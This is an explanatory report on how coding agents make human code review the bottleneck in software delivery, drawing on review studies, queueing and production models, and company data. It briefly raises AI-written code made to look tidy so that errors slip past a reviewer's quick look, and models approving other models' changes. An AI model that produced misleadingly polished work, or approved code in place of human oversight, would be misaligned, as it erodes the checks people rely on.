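# Human code review when proposing a change costs almost nothing

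## What code review does and what it costs

Code review is the step in software development at which a person reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. The reviewer, normally a colleague of whoever wrote the change, looks for mistakes, asks for explanations and revisions, and then accepts or rejects the change. The practice is standard at software companies and in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose to alter. Until recently, nearly all proposed changes were written by people. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code by themselves, can now submit changes too. Producing a change this way takes very little effort, but the time people have for review has grown little. Newman, Bird and colleagues write in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) that many organisations now receive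 more changes than they can review.

### One change, from submission to merge

A software team keeps its code in a shared codebase, with a tool that records every change. To change the code, a developer edits a copy and submits the difference as a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before anyone merges it (accepts it into the shared codebase). Meta calls a pull request a diff. Whoever submits a pull request is its author and is responsible for it, even if a coding agent wrote every line.

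Suppose a developer at an online shop finds that the checkout charges sales tax on gift cards. She changes about twenty lines in two files, adds a test that buys a gift card and checks the total, and writes a short description of what she changed and why.

The first check on every pull request is a set of automated tests, which are programs that report whether the code produces the expected results. Here they would place imaginary orders and check the totals. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the process at Google, where a failed check stops a change unless the developer deliberately overrides it, and other programs comment on style and common mistakes. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so if nobody wrote one for refunding a gift card, every test will pass even if those refunds no longer work.

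The reviewer's job is to address that gap. He opens a page that shows the old and new lines together and comments on particular lines, perhaps asking whether the refund code relies on the same tax calculation. The author answers or revises the code and uploads a new version, and they repeat the process until every comment is resolved. More than 80% of Google's changes took at most one such round. The reviewer then approves the change, traditionally with "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), and the author merges it.

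On GitHub, the hosting service that popularised the pull request, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *About pull request reviews*. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that a request for changes blocks a merge only if the project has set a rule that makes it do so, and that administrators can merge a pull request nobody has approved. Projects can also set GitHub to cancel an approval when someone adds new code afterwards.

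All of this concerns approval, the recorded decision to allow a merge. Inspection, which means reading and understanding a change well enough to judge it, leaves no comparable record. A reviewer who spent forty minutes on the gift-card fix produces the same entry as one who glanced at the green tick beside the tests.

### From meetings to comments

Code review began as a meeting. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described an inspection at IBM by four people, who were a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, its coder and a tester. After an overview, each of them studied the material alone. They then met, and one person talked through every piece of logic while the others looked for errors. They did not discuss solutions at the meeting. The coder made the repairs afterwards and the moderator checked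 them. If the rework touched more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspected it again.

The process was deliberately slow. Fagan gave a rate of 125 lines an hour for private preparation and 150 for the meeting, and advised against sessions longer than two hours because people stopped finding errors. He put the full process at 90 to 100 person-hours for systems programming, and his hourly rates imply that this was for roughly a thousand lines. He justified the time on the grounds that an error found late cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix. On a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code caught 82% of all the errors found up to six months into use. The project took 46.5 programmer-days against a forecast of 62. But this was one small program, the forecast came from an estimating tool, and Fagan warned that IBM's results might not apply in other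 settings.

Few teams kept holding inspection meetings. By one estimate from the early 1990s, getting four people into a room wasted about a fifth of the time an inspection took. Open-source developers, scattered across the world, emailed their changes to one another instead, and in the 2000s companies began building web tools for the same purpose. Review became asynchronous, with author and reviewer each looking at the change when it suited them. It also became lighter. At Google, the median change that Sadowski and colleagues examined was 24 lines long, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer.

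### What teams want from it

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft about why they reviewed code. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of them. Another 39% put code improvement first, by which they meant readability, consistency and keeping to the team's conventions. Only 9% put keeping the team aware of changes first, and 8% chose spreading knowledge. Yet 16 of the 17 people interviewed for the study brought up learning without being asked about it.

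An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand. The company also welcomed catching bugs and having a second person who knew each part of the system, in case the first one left.

These studies also describe accountability as a purpose of review, though they use other words for it. Managers at Microsoft wanted to prevent anyone from changing the code "secretly". Google requires an owner of the code to approve changes to it. If a change breaks something, the approval identifies someone besides the author who agreed to it. This purpose has become more explicit as agents write more of the code. Newman and colleagues note that OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, require human review of every pull request and give human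 responsibility as one reason.

These goals demand very different amounts of work. Bacchelli and Bird asked their respondents how well a reviewer must understand a change to achieve each one. Respondents said that finding defects required the most understanding, followed by proposing a better solution, and that both required much more than the other goals. A reviewer can tell from a quick look that a colleague has changed the code that calculates tax, but will rarely see from it that the change is wrong.

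### What reviewers found before coding agents

The main studies of what review achieves date from 2013 to 2018 and describe people reading code that other people wrote. They no longer reflect current practice, but they are still the best baseline available.

Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from Microsoft's review tool by hand. Code improvements were the most common type, at 29%, followed by questions and answers about what a change meant. Defects accounted for 14%. Of those 78 comments, 65 concerned logic errors, mostly simple ones such as a case the author had overlooked, and only six raised a high-level problem. The sample may understate the share of defects, because the researchers drew it from threads with at least two comments, which excluded any defect that a reviewer pointed out in one comment and the author fixed without replying. But the interviews are consistent with the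 comment data. Several people complained that reviewers focused on formatting because it was easy, and others admitted looking only for obvious bugs in code they did not know.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), also from Microsoft, reports that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. The paper is a short companion to a talk and does not describe the samples behind these percentages.

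The title also claims more than the figure can support, as Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* argues. The share of comments that concern defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. Suppose a reviewer leaves twenty comments, three about bugs and seventeen about naming. The reviewer caught every bug if the change contained three, but only a tenth of them if it contained thirty. Fagan measured the share of errors caught, as a proportion of all errors known later, but neither Microsoft paper did.

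Google's data have the same gap, but they suggest why finding few bugs per change can still be worthwhile. Of 44 developers surveyed about a change that had just gone through review, two said the comments had found a bug. Google's developers were merging about 20,000 changes every working day, so one bug in every 22 changes would be about 900 a day, though the sample is far too small to extrapolate from with any confidence. All 44 respondents agreed that review at the company was valuable. *Contemporary Peer Code Review Practices and Associated Benefits* (Bosu, 2015) surveyed developers at Microsoft and on 36 open-source projects, who also saw the main benefits as shared knowledge, working relationships, better designs and maintainable code.

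There is firmer evidence that reviews are better when the reviewer knows the code. According to Czerwonka and colleagues, developers at Microsoft judged only 33% of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the codebase, but about 67% by the reviewer's third time there. Comments were also less useful when a review covered 20 files or more. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of respondents said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and one explained that even a small change to unfamiliar code may mean reading far more than the change itself. Hours alone are therefore a poor measure of review capacity, the amount of change that the available reviewers can inspect properly in a given time, because it also depends on which reviewers know the code.

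### The bill in hours

The best measurement of time spent reviewing comes from Google, because Sadowski and colleagues took it from logs. They counted the time between consecutive actions on a change as reviewing if the gap was no more than ten minutes. Over five weeks from October 2016, developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, with a median of 2.6. The median developer reviewed four changes a week, so a typical review took about 40 minutes, although dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate.

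Other sources give higher figures. Czerwonka and colleagues quote six hours a week, from a 2013 survey. Monperrus (2026), who argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should replace human reviewers, says review takes 10 to 15% of working hours and cites the Google study, but that study's figure of 3.2 hours is 8% of a forty-hour week. In the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, at one large software company, the median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours. That may reflect heavier review loads, but it may also reflect the survey method, since people estimated their own time and the researchers had invited only those who had recently commented in a code repository.

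Review also takes the author's time. At Google, a change takes about 60 minutes of its author's active attention between being sent for review and being merged, according to a figure cited in *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026). Authors also have to wait for reviews, which took a median of under four hours from start to finish at Google and about 24 hours at Microsoft. A developer who has moved on to other work in the meantime has to refamiliarize herself with the change when the comments arrive.

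### Why one kind of review could serve every change

For a long time, the work of reviewing stayed in proportion to the work of writing without anyone managing it. With one reviewer per change, if each member of a team writes three pull requests a week, each must also review three. Google's figures were close to that, with the median developer writing about three changes a week and reviewing four. The time it took to write changes limited how many needed review. Finding a fault, working out a repair and getting it to run could easily take a day, so nobody could produce enough changes to overwhelm a colleague.

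Because the total time spent on review was manageable, teams could put every change through the same process, from a redesign of the payment system to a corrected spelling. This wasted some time, though usually only a few minutes per change. The Google developers least satisfied with a review tended to be those who had changed only a word or a couple of lines, and in 2015 Czerwonka and colleagues asked what teams gained by reviewing all changes the same way. But a uniform rule meant that teams didn't have to argue about which changes needed review.

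The slow work of writing a change also taught its author why it worked. The developer at the online shop had traced the tax calculation and tried her fix, so a reviewer with a question could go and ask her. The reviewers Bacchelli and Bird studied took their questions to the author in person in 20 to 40% of cases.

### What "almost nothing" covers

A coding agent does most of the drafting. The same developer can now describe the gift-card fault in two sentences, do something else for a while, and come back to a finished pull request with its test and description. When people say that the cost of proposing a change is falling toward zero, they mean that it now takes only a few minutes of somebody's attention and some computing.

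The computing costs money and may be expensive in bulk. Bhati lists charges for the model, the tools it calls, test runs and repeated attempts, and cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. Long, difficult tasks use a lot of computing, but the computing for a twenty-line fix is likely to cost much less than an hour of a developer's time.

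Understanding a change takes as much work as it did before, but an author who uses an agent no longer has to do that work to produce the code. She can submit code she has barely read. If the reviewer then asks why the refund total is calculated twice, she has to find out, or ask the agent and judge whether its answer is right. The reviewer must do whatever work she skips, from a worse starting position, or leave it undone.

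Someone also still has to answer for the change and repair it if it fails in use, and other developers will have to read it for as long as it stays in the codebase. The hour that Google developers spend on their own change during review comes entirely after they finish the first draft. Google has built an AI system that does part of that work by proposing edits in response to reviewers' comments, but someone who understands both the edit and the reviewer's objection still has to decide whether the edit meets it.

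## Why reviewing becomes the limit when writing is cheap

Coding agents speed up writing code so much that reviewing it can become the slower step. Writing code even faster then adds little to what the team delivers and can make its delays much worse.

### The slower stage sets the pace

Suppose the developers at the online shop write six changes a day between them and have the time and knowledge to review ten. (All the numbers for the shop are illustrative.) If every change is acceptable, the team merges all six. If coding agents raise the number written to nine, the team merges nine, and customers get the full benefit of the faster writing. If agents raise it to thirty, the team can merge only ten, so writing five times as many changes increases delivery by only two thirds.

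*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) connects this pattern to the theory of constraints, in which the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt argued that speeding up a step other than the bottleneck doesn't raise a system's output. Drafting a change faster doesn't reduce the work of reviewing it, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes reviewers' attention as a limited project resource.

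The reviewer also has to inspect the changes he rejects. If he rejects one in ten, ten inspections produce nine merged changes. If the agents' drafts are worse and he rejects four in ten, the same ten inspections produce six, the number the team started with.

### Queues form before reviewers run out of time

On this reasoning, a team that can inspect ten changes a day should cope easily with nine and a half. It won't, because changes arrive at uneven intervals and some take much longer to inspect than others. Reviewers who have nothing to do on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from submission to the end of review:

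average time in days = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The table applies the formula to a capacity of ten changes per day, with arrivals also measured in changes per day. Utilisation is the share of capacity that arriving work takes up, and the number of open changes is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time.

| Arrivals per day | Utilisation | Average time | Open changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 0.33 days | 2.3 |
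| 8.6 | 86% | 0.7 days | 6.1 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| More than 10 | Over 100% | Grows without end | Grows without end |

In every row, the inspection itself takes a tenth of a working day, or 48 minutes, and the rest of the time is waiting. Going from 7 to 8.6 arrivals a day adds less than a quarter to the work but more than doubles the average total time. Another 10% increase in arrivals nearly triples that time. At 12 arrivals a day there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by two changes every day, reaching 40 after four weeks.

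Larger changes do the same harm by lowering capacity. If the average change takes 25% longer to inspect, the shop's reviewers can handle eight a day instead of ten, and with seven arriving the average time rises from a third of a day to a full day. If it takes 50% longer, capacity falls to 6.7 and the backlog grows without end, even though developers submit no more changes than before. Capacity also falls from ten to eight if one change in four needs a second full inspection. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a study of patent offices, courts and academic journals, defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. A count of pull requests therefore understates the load if agents also make them longer.

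The simple formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, that inspection times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), and that the whole team works through one queue like a single reviewer. It also assumes that nobody speeds up, skips a change or withdraws one. Real teams break all of these assumptions. A developer who leaves several agents running overnight may submit a batch of changes in the morning, which makes waits longer. If only two people know the payment code, they can be overloaded while their colleagues have time to spare. For this reason, *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) defines capacity as the time of the scarce reviewing group, which may be a few senior people, rather than the size of the staff.

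Their model also drops the assumption about inspection times. The average wait before review starts is the product of three terms:

wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average inspection time

Here u is utilisation, and c is the standard deviation of inspection times divided by their average. In the simple model c is 1, so the middle term is also 1, and with 8.6 arrivals a day the wait is about 0.6 days. If inspection times vary more, so that c² is 3, the wait doubles even though the average inspection time stays the same. If every inspection took the same time, the wait would halve. The exact delays in the table depend on these assumptions, but the steep rise near full utilisation comes from the first term and appears in every case.

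Bartolucci and Vivo also count the time spent repairing errors that got through review. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, plus a 15% chance of an error that leads to more work later, for an average of 51 minutes. AI saves time on average, but occasional long repairs make the work much less predictable. If a manual team would be busy half the time with these tasks, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. AI shortens the wait only if the manual team would have been busy more than 76% of the time.

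These figures are a theoretical illustration and assume a fixed number of tasks, but that number tends to rise when changes take less effort to write. If the human time per task falls by 15%, the team can do about 18% more tasks in the same total time. If the number of tasks grows by more than that, the team has more work than before it adopted AI.

### How far extra code can make up for scarce review

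The pipeline treats code and review as ingredients in a fixed recipe, where more of one is useless without more of the other. That is slightly too strict. A team with plenty of cheap code can use some of it for extra tests, for example, which make each change easier to judge. Economists describe such partial trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

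output = (a·code^r + (1 − a)·review^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Code and review are measured relative to today's amounts, so both start at 1, as does output. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much output depends on code. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. As s approaches zero, the function approaches the pipeline, in which output equals the smaller input.

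Take s = 0.25, the value that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate from GitHub data, and an illustrative weight of a = 0.5. Then r is −3. Doubling code while review stays the same gives

(0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5 × 1^−3)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

or 21% more output. As code grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves 0.5^(−1/3), which is about 1.26. An infinite amount of code raises output by only 26%, and the first doubling provides most of that. Once code is that plentiful, output is proportional to review, so 10% more review gives 10% more output.

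The result depends heavily on s, as these figures for a = 0.5 show.

| Elasticity s | Gain from twice the code | Gain from ten times the code | Gain from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weight. Demirer and colleagues find that a weight of about 0.75 fits their data best. At that weight, doubling code raises output by 43% and unlimited code raises it by 59%. There is a ceiling whenever s is below 1, but a small error in s or the weight changes its height a lot.

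All these calculations hold the amount of review constant. Demirer and colleagues make the same simplification, but acknowledge that developers would in practice shift effort between tasks.

### Why review hours are hard to add quickly

The limit doesn't come from a shortage of working hours as such, because developers could use the time agents save them on writing to review. Suppose each of ten developers at the shop used to write code for fifteen hours a week and review for four. If agents save each of them eight hours of writing, review time could triple to twelve hours a week each, which on paper is enough for all thirty changes a day.

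But the time developers save on writing code can't all go to reviewing it. They spend some of it instructing agents and checking what comes back. Inspection is also tiring. Fagan limited his inspection sessions to two hours, so twelve hours of review a week would take six sessions. And a developer with a free afternoon may not know the code that needs reviewing. Reviewers at Microsoft wrote useful comments about twice as often once they had some experience of the code, and people who leave most of the writing to agents have fewer chances to gain that experience.

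Hiring adds review capacity even more slowly, because new developers have to learn the codebase before they can judge changes to it, and they learn it partly from reviewers who are already short of time. *Congestion in Onboarding Workers and Sticky R&D* (2023) finds evidence of this kind of congestion in productivity data on GitHub developers. A company that hires many people at once may therefore have less review capacity for a while.

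In the long run, the supply of skilled reviewers depends on who gets to practise. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) models an economy in which junior workers learn to judge work by doing it. If agents take over the junior work and companies hire fewer beginners, the number of experienced reviewers stays the same for some years and then falls, because too few people were trained to replace those who leave. Gan says nobody has yet tested this prediction.

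Even a large one-off increase in review capacity may not last long if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the load compounds at 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, assuming capacity doesn't grow again. If capacity could grow as fast as the load, reviewers would keep up indefinitely.

### What happens when too many changes arrive

If a team's reviewers now receive fifteen changes a day but can still inspect only ten properly, changes will wait longer, reviewers will inspect each one less thoroughly, or the team will have to accept fewer for review. The team can combine these responses, but it can avoid all three only by adding review capacity or reducing the work each review requires.

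If the team accepts every change for review and the reviewers keep to their usual standard, the queue grows by five a day. After four weeks, a hundred changes are waiting, which is ten days' work. Meanwhile, other developers edit the surrounding code, so some authors have to update their changes before anyone can merge them, and reviewers may have to look at them again. The delay is at least visible in the number of open pull requests.

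If reviewers cut each inspection from 48 minutes to 32, they can review all fifteen changes. They could also inspect ten properly and approve the other five unread. In both cases the queue disappears and the number of merged changes goes up. The reduced scrutiny is hard to see because an approval looks the same whether or not anyone inspected the change.

Gan gives a formula for how much of the output a team can still check when there is more than its people can handle:

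share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity / human work required)

Here m is the share of the checking that programs can do regardless of how many changes there are. If automated tests cover 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the team checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of changes doubles and people have no more time, the share checked falls to 40%. It wouldn't fall if tests could do all the checking. The formula measures only whether checking takes place, so it doesn't predict how many faults will get through.

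Evidence from patent offices suggests that less time leads to more lenient decisions. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Examining a patent differs from reviewing code, but both require an expert to decide how thoroughly to check something that looks acceptable.

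Cutting back on inspection can be a reasonable decision for a reviewer whose queue is long, because every minute he spends on one change delays all the others. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at a change, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and inspects it only if that chance is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of a minute's delay to the queue / (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

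A longer queue makes delay more harmful, which raises the risk of error that reviewers will accept without checking a change. In one of the paper's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and this threshold rises from 11% to 33%. Reviewers then let through changes with a one in four chance of an error. The model assumes that people can estimate risk at a glance, which may be too optimistic for code that an agent has written to look tidy.

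If a team admits fewer changes, reviewers can keep waits short and still inspect each change carefully. The team could limit how many changes each author may have open. The preprint archive arXiv set a similar limit in 2026, allowing each submitter two papers a month. Such a limit also turns away good work. Having someone pick out the best changes first would, as Naito points out, use the same scarce time that the limit is meant to protect.

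*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets more expensive, organisations will usually use unverified work rather than slow down. One company's experience partly supports this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Changes took longer to get through, but the company also let the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fall from 89% to 68%.

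### What would move the limit elsewhere

The limit depends on how much human time each change needs, so it would ease if agents wrote code that was quicker to judge. Demirer and colleagues model an agent's usable output as the smaller of what it produces and what people have time to review. If the shop's reviewers could cover three times as much code per hour, they could handle thirty changes a day with no extra hours. If the code needed no review, reviewers would no longer limit output.

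Better code reduces repair work whatever the reviewers do, but it reduces inspection time only if they decide to inspect less, and they need some reason to trust the code before they do. Naito warns that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain. Monperrus regards mandatory human review of agents' code as unstable and would remove the constraint by having other agents verify the code.

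People could also check less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and shows that when AI performs several in a row, a person needs to check only the final result. If an agent finds the gift-card fault, writes the fix and tests it, a developer has one pull request to inspect, but might have checked the agent's work three times if they had gone step by step. The model assumes, however, that checking the result takes the same effort however many steps came before it. That may be true of a short report, but it is less plausible for code, where a longer chain of work often leaves a larger change to read.

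Faster reading would also help, and AI tools that summarise changes or point out likely problems might make it possible, but there is little sign of this yet in the survey by Newman and colleagues. Respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.16). This doesn't show that the tools make matters worse, since people with too much to review have more reason to try them. 82% of respondents had used AI for review, so low adoption isn't the obstacle.

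If reviewing did become much faster, something else would become the slowest stage, and in some teams it may be already. Somebody has to decide what the shop should build and agree the details with colleagues. A blog post about the paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, makes this point with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up:

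overall speed = 1 / ((1 − P) + P / S)

P is the share of the work that speeds up, and S is how many times faster it gets. The post infers that P is about 35% by comparing growth in the code developers saved with growth in the software they released. Even if that part took no time, the work overall would be only 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5, times as fast. The post attributes the other 65% to review, finding and defining tasks, planning, and meetings. The calculation can't separate these, so it doesn't show how much of the limit is due to review.

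DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developer productivity, looked at whether teams that complete pull requests faster also complete more of them. Longer completion times were associated with lower output at organisations that handle many pull requests. DX found no meaningful relationship at organisations that handle few, which suggests that something other than review limits their output.

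## What measurements in companies and open repositories show

After companies adopt coding agents, their developers submit many more pull requests, reviews take longer, and finished work increases much less than code does. A shortage of review would produce this pattern, but other bottlenecks could produce parts of it too.

### What changed at companies that adopted agents

The most detailed evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. They used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records include pull requests, calendars and entries in Jira, a program teams use to list tasks and mark them done. In the paper's August 2026 version, the records cover about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026.

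Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares companies that adopted agents at different times. Comparing companies that use agents with companies that don't would be misleading, because eager adopters may have been growing faster anyway. Suppose one company adopts agents in March and another in September. If pull requests rise by 30% at the first company and 10% at the second by summer, the method attributes the extra 20 percentage points to agents. It combines many such comparisons into an average effect.

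The method assumes that without agents, early and late adopters would have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials take much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if companies that expected a busy year rushed the approval. Long-run effects are also hard to estimate because few non-adopters remain for comparison. By the end of the data, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

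A new version of the paper in November 2026 extended the data to August and covered 720,542 engineers at 655 companies. Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The table compares them with those of the August version, which the press reported in October.

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
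| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Review time | +49% (submission to merge) | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The main difference is in finished work. A team resolves a Jira issue once the code for it is in use, so resolved issues are closer to what customers receive than pull requests are. The August version found no statistically significant increase in resolved issues and ruled out one of more than 12%. November's estimate is 13.7%, just above that limit. Both results can be right, because the later data include five more months of better agents and a somewhat different set of companies. But October's news that agents had brought no measurable increase in finished work is now out of date. The newer estimate suggests that finished work increased roughly a third as much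 as code did, though the exact figure is very uncertain.

The November figures imply that each pull request contained only about 6% more code than before, but companies resolved about 16% fewer issues per pull request. There were 35.7% more pull requests and 38.6% more comments on each, so the total number of comments rose by nearly 90%.

Counting issues would understate the gain if each issue had become a bigger job. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. They also looked at AI assistants, the earlier tools that suggest code while a person writes it. In the August version, these assistants raised the number of pull requests by only 5%, which wasn't statistically significant, and had no clear effect on finished work.

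### Whether slow review explains the missing output

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review becomes the bottleneck when companies adopt agents. In the August version, the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. A few very slow reviews can raise these averages a lot, so they aren't comparable with Google's median of under four hours. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled, according to Infobae.

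Woodruff reports that, in the November data, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and the review itself then took 58.5% longer. If the only change were more pull requests, the wait would grow but each review would take about as long as before. The longer reviews suggest that the changes had also become harder to judge or needed more correction, though an author who is slow to reply can also lengthen a review.

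Output can rise even when reviews take longer. Suppose a company receives ten pull requests a day and each takes 7.03 days to merge, so about 70 are open at any time. After the company adopts agents, it receives 12.3 a day and each takes 10.48 days, so about 129 are open. If the number open stays at 129, the company is closing 12.3 a day, 23% more than before, although each change reaches customers about three and a half days later.

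If output rises by less than the number of pull requests, reviewers might also be rejecting more changes, or authors abandoning more of them. Each merged pull request might achieve less, perhaps because more of them repair faults in earlier ones. Or merged work might be held up at a later stage. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can change the quality of the code as well as the amount, so drafts can get worse. If they do, review limits output partly because reviewers have to turn poor drafts into acceptable ones.

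Companies might also have used the time they saved to employ fewer engineers, in which case output could stay flat without any bottleneck. The August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but not a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers, which could hide a good deal of extra productivity.

Jellyfish suggested other explanations when it presented a preliminary version of the study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Its list included code review, but also design, testing, coordination between teams and deciding what to build. Developers might spend the time they save on more thorough testing or on tidying old code, which doesn't show up as new features. Companies might also be giving agents mostly low-priority work. Jellyfish said at the time that pull requests in its data were moving through the pipeline faster, so the slowdown that Chen and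 Stratton later found doesn't appear in every period or on every measure.

Builds and automated tests are another possible bottleneck. CircleCI, which sells a service for running them, has data on 28 million workflows, the automated sequences that build and test a change. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, these data show a lot of activity on branches, the separate copies where developers work on changes, but flat or falling throughput on the main version of the code. Slow review or failing tests could cause that gap. O'Reilly also cites a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. She said that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks. She also singled out the systems that build and test code.

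There is still fairly good evidence that review is at least part of the explanation, because review changed in several ways at once when companies adopted agents. Companies also moved people into reviewing. In the August version, the share of employees who review code rose by 14%, which suggests that reviewers were short of time.

The November version also found no significant change in bug reports per developer. If companies had coped with the extra changes mainly by approving them unread, bug reports should have gone up. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams respond in that way, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He still cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bugs in Jira is a poor measure of outages, on which the paper has no data. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed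 described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began to require a senior engineer's approval for all such code.

### How much of the reviewing AI does

AI review tools are common at these companies, but people still do most of the reviewing. Woodruff puts adoption at 79.1% of companies in the November version. In the August version, AI wrote 23.3% of review comments, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

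Press reports disagree about what another figure, 10.8%, measures. Infobae, in a passage about reviewing, presents it as the share of pull requests in which AI took part. UA.News says AI was responsible for 10.8% of all pull requests, which sounds more like writing them. If the figure refers to reviewing, AI reviewers wrote more than twice as many comments per pull request where they were active as the average pull request received from everyone.

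If Chen and Stratton's count includes comments from AI reviewers, some of the 35% increase in comments may not come from people. Where there used to be 100 comments there would now be 135, and if AI wrote 23.3% of those, people would have written about 104. The extra comments would then not be evidence that people are reading code more carefully, though this problem doesn't affect the longer waits.

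The company that He and colleagues studied went much further. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests each. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Within months of the order, AI was reviewing more pull requests than humans were.

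He and colleagues consider this strong evidence that AI raised the number of merged pull requests, but warn that the size of the effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. They also note that merged pull requests are only a proxy for productivity. The order makes that proxy less reliable, because a developer can meet such a target by splitting one change into two.

### What faster review could be worth

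Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. Woodruff reports that if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Those are average increases of about 10% and 35% a year.

The first figure is very close to the 59% ceiling that the CES formula gave with Demirer and colleagues' values, but this is probably a coincidence, because the two models use different data and measure different things.

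The simulation depends on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that code will still need review. Chen and Stratton think the bottleneck could shrink considerably if AI wrote code good enough to need less checking, Infobae reports, though their data showed no such improvement yet. The other is that faster review is still real review. A company could cut its review times by making changes easier to understand, or by letting a model approve another model's work. Woodruff points out that both would look the same on a dashboard, and worries that a figure as large as 341.4% will push companies towards model approval.

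### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 individual developers, combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used GitHub's AI tools. They measured output at several stages. A developer saves work in small batches called commits, submits one or more commits as a pull request, and may eventually publish a release, a numbered version of the software for other people to use.

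The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers from the same year who showed no public sign of using AI might have been using it privately. People also tend to pick up new tools when they start a burst of work, so the researchers required the matched developer to have submitted a pull request on the corresponding date. They then compared output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when any initial burst should have passed.

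They then ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid version of GitHub, showed no lasting increase in commits. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more. Some of that increase may come from Docker making people more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that busy periods could explain. The effects for AI agents were much larger.

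| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests created | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
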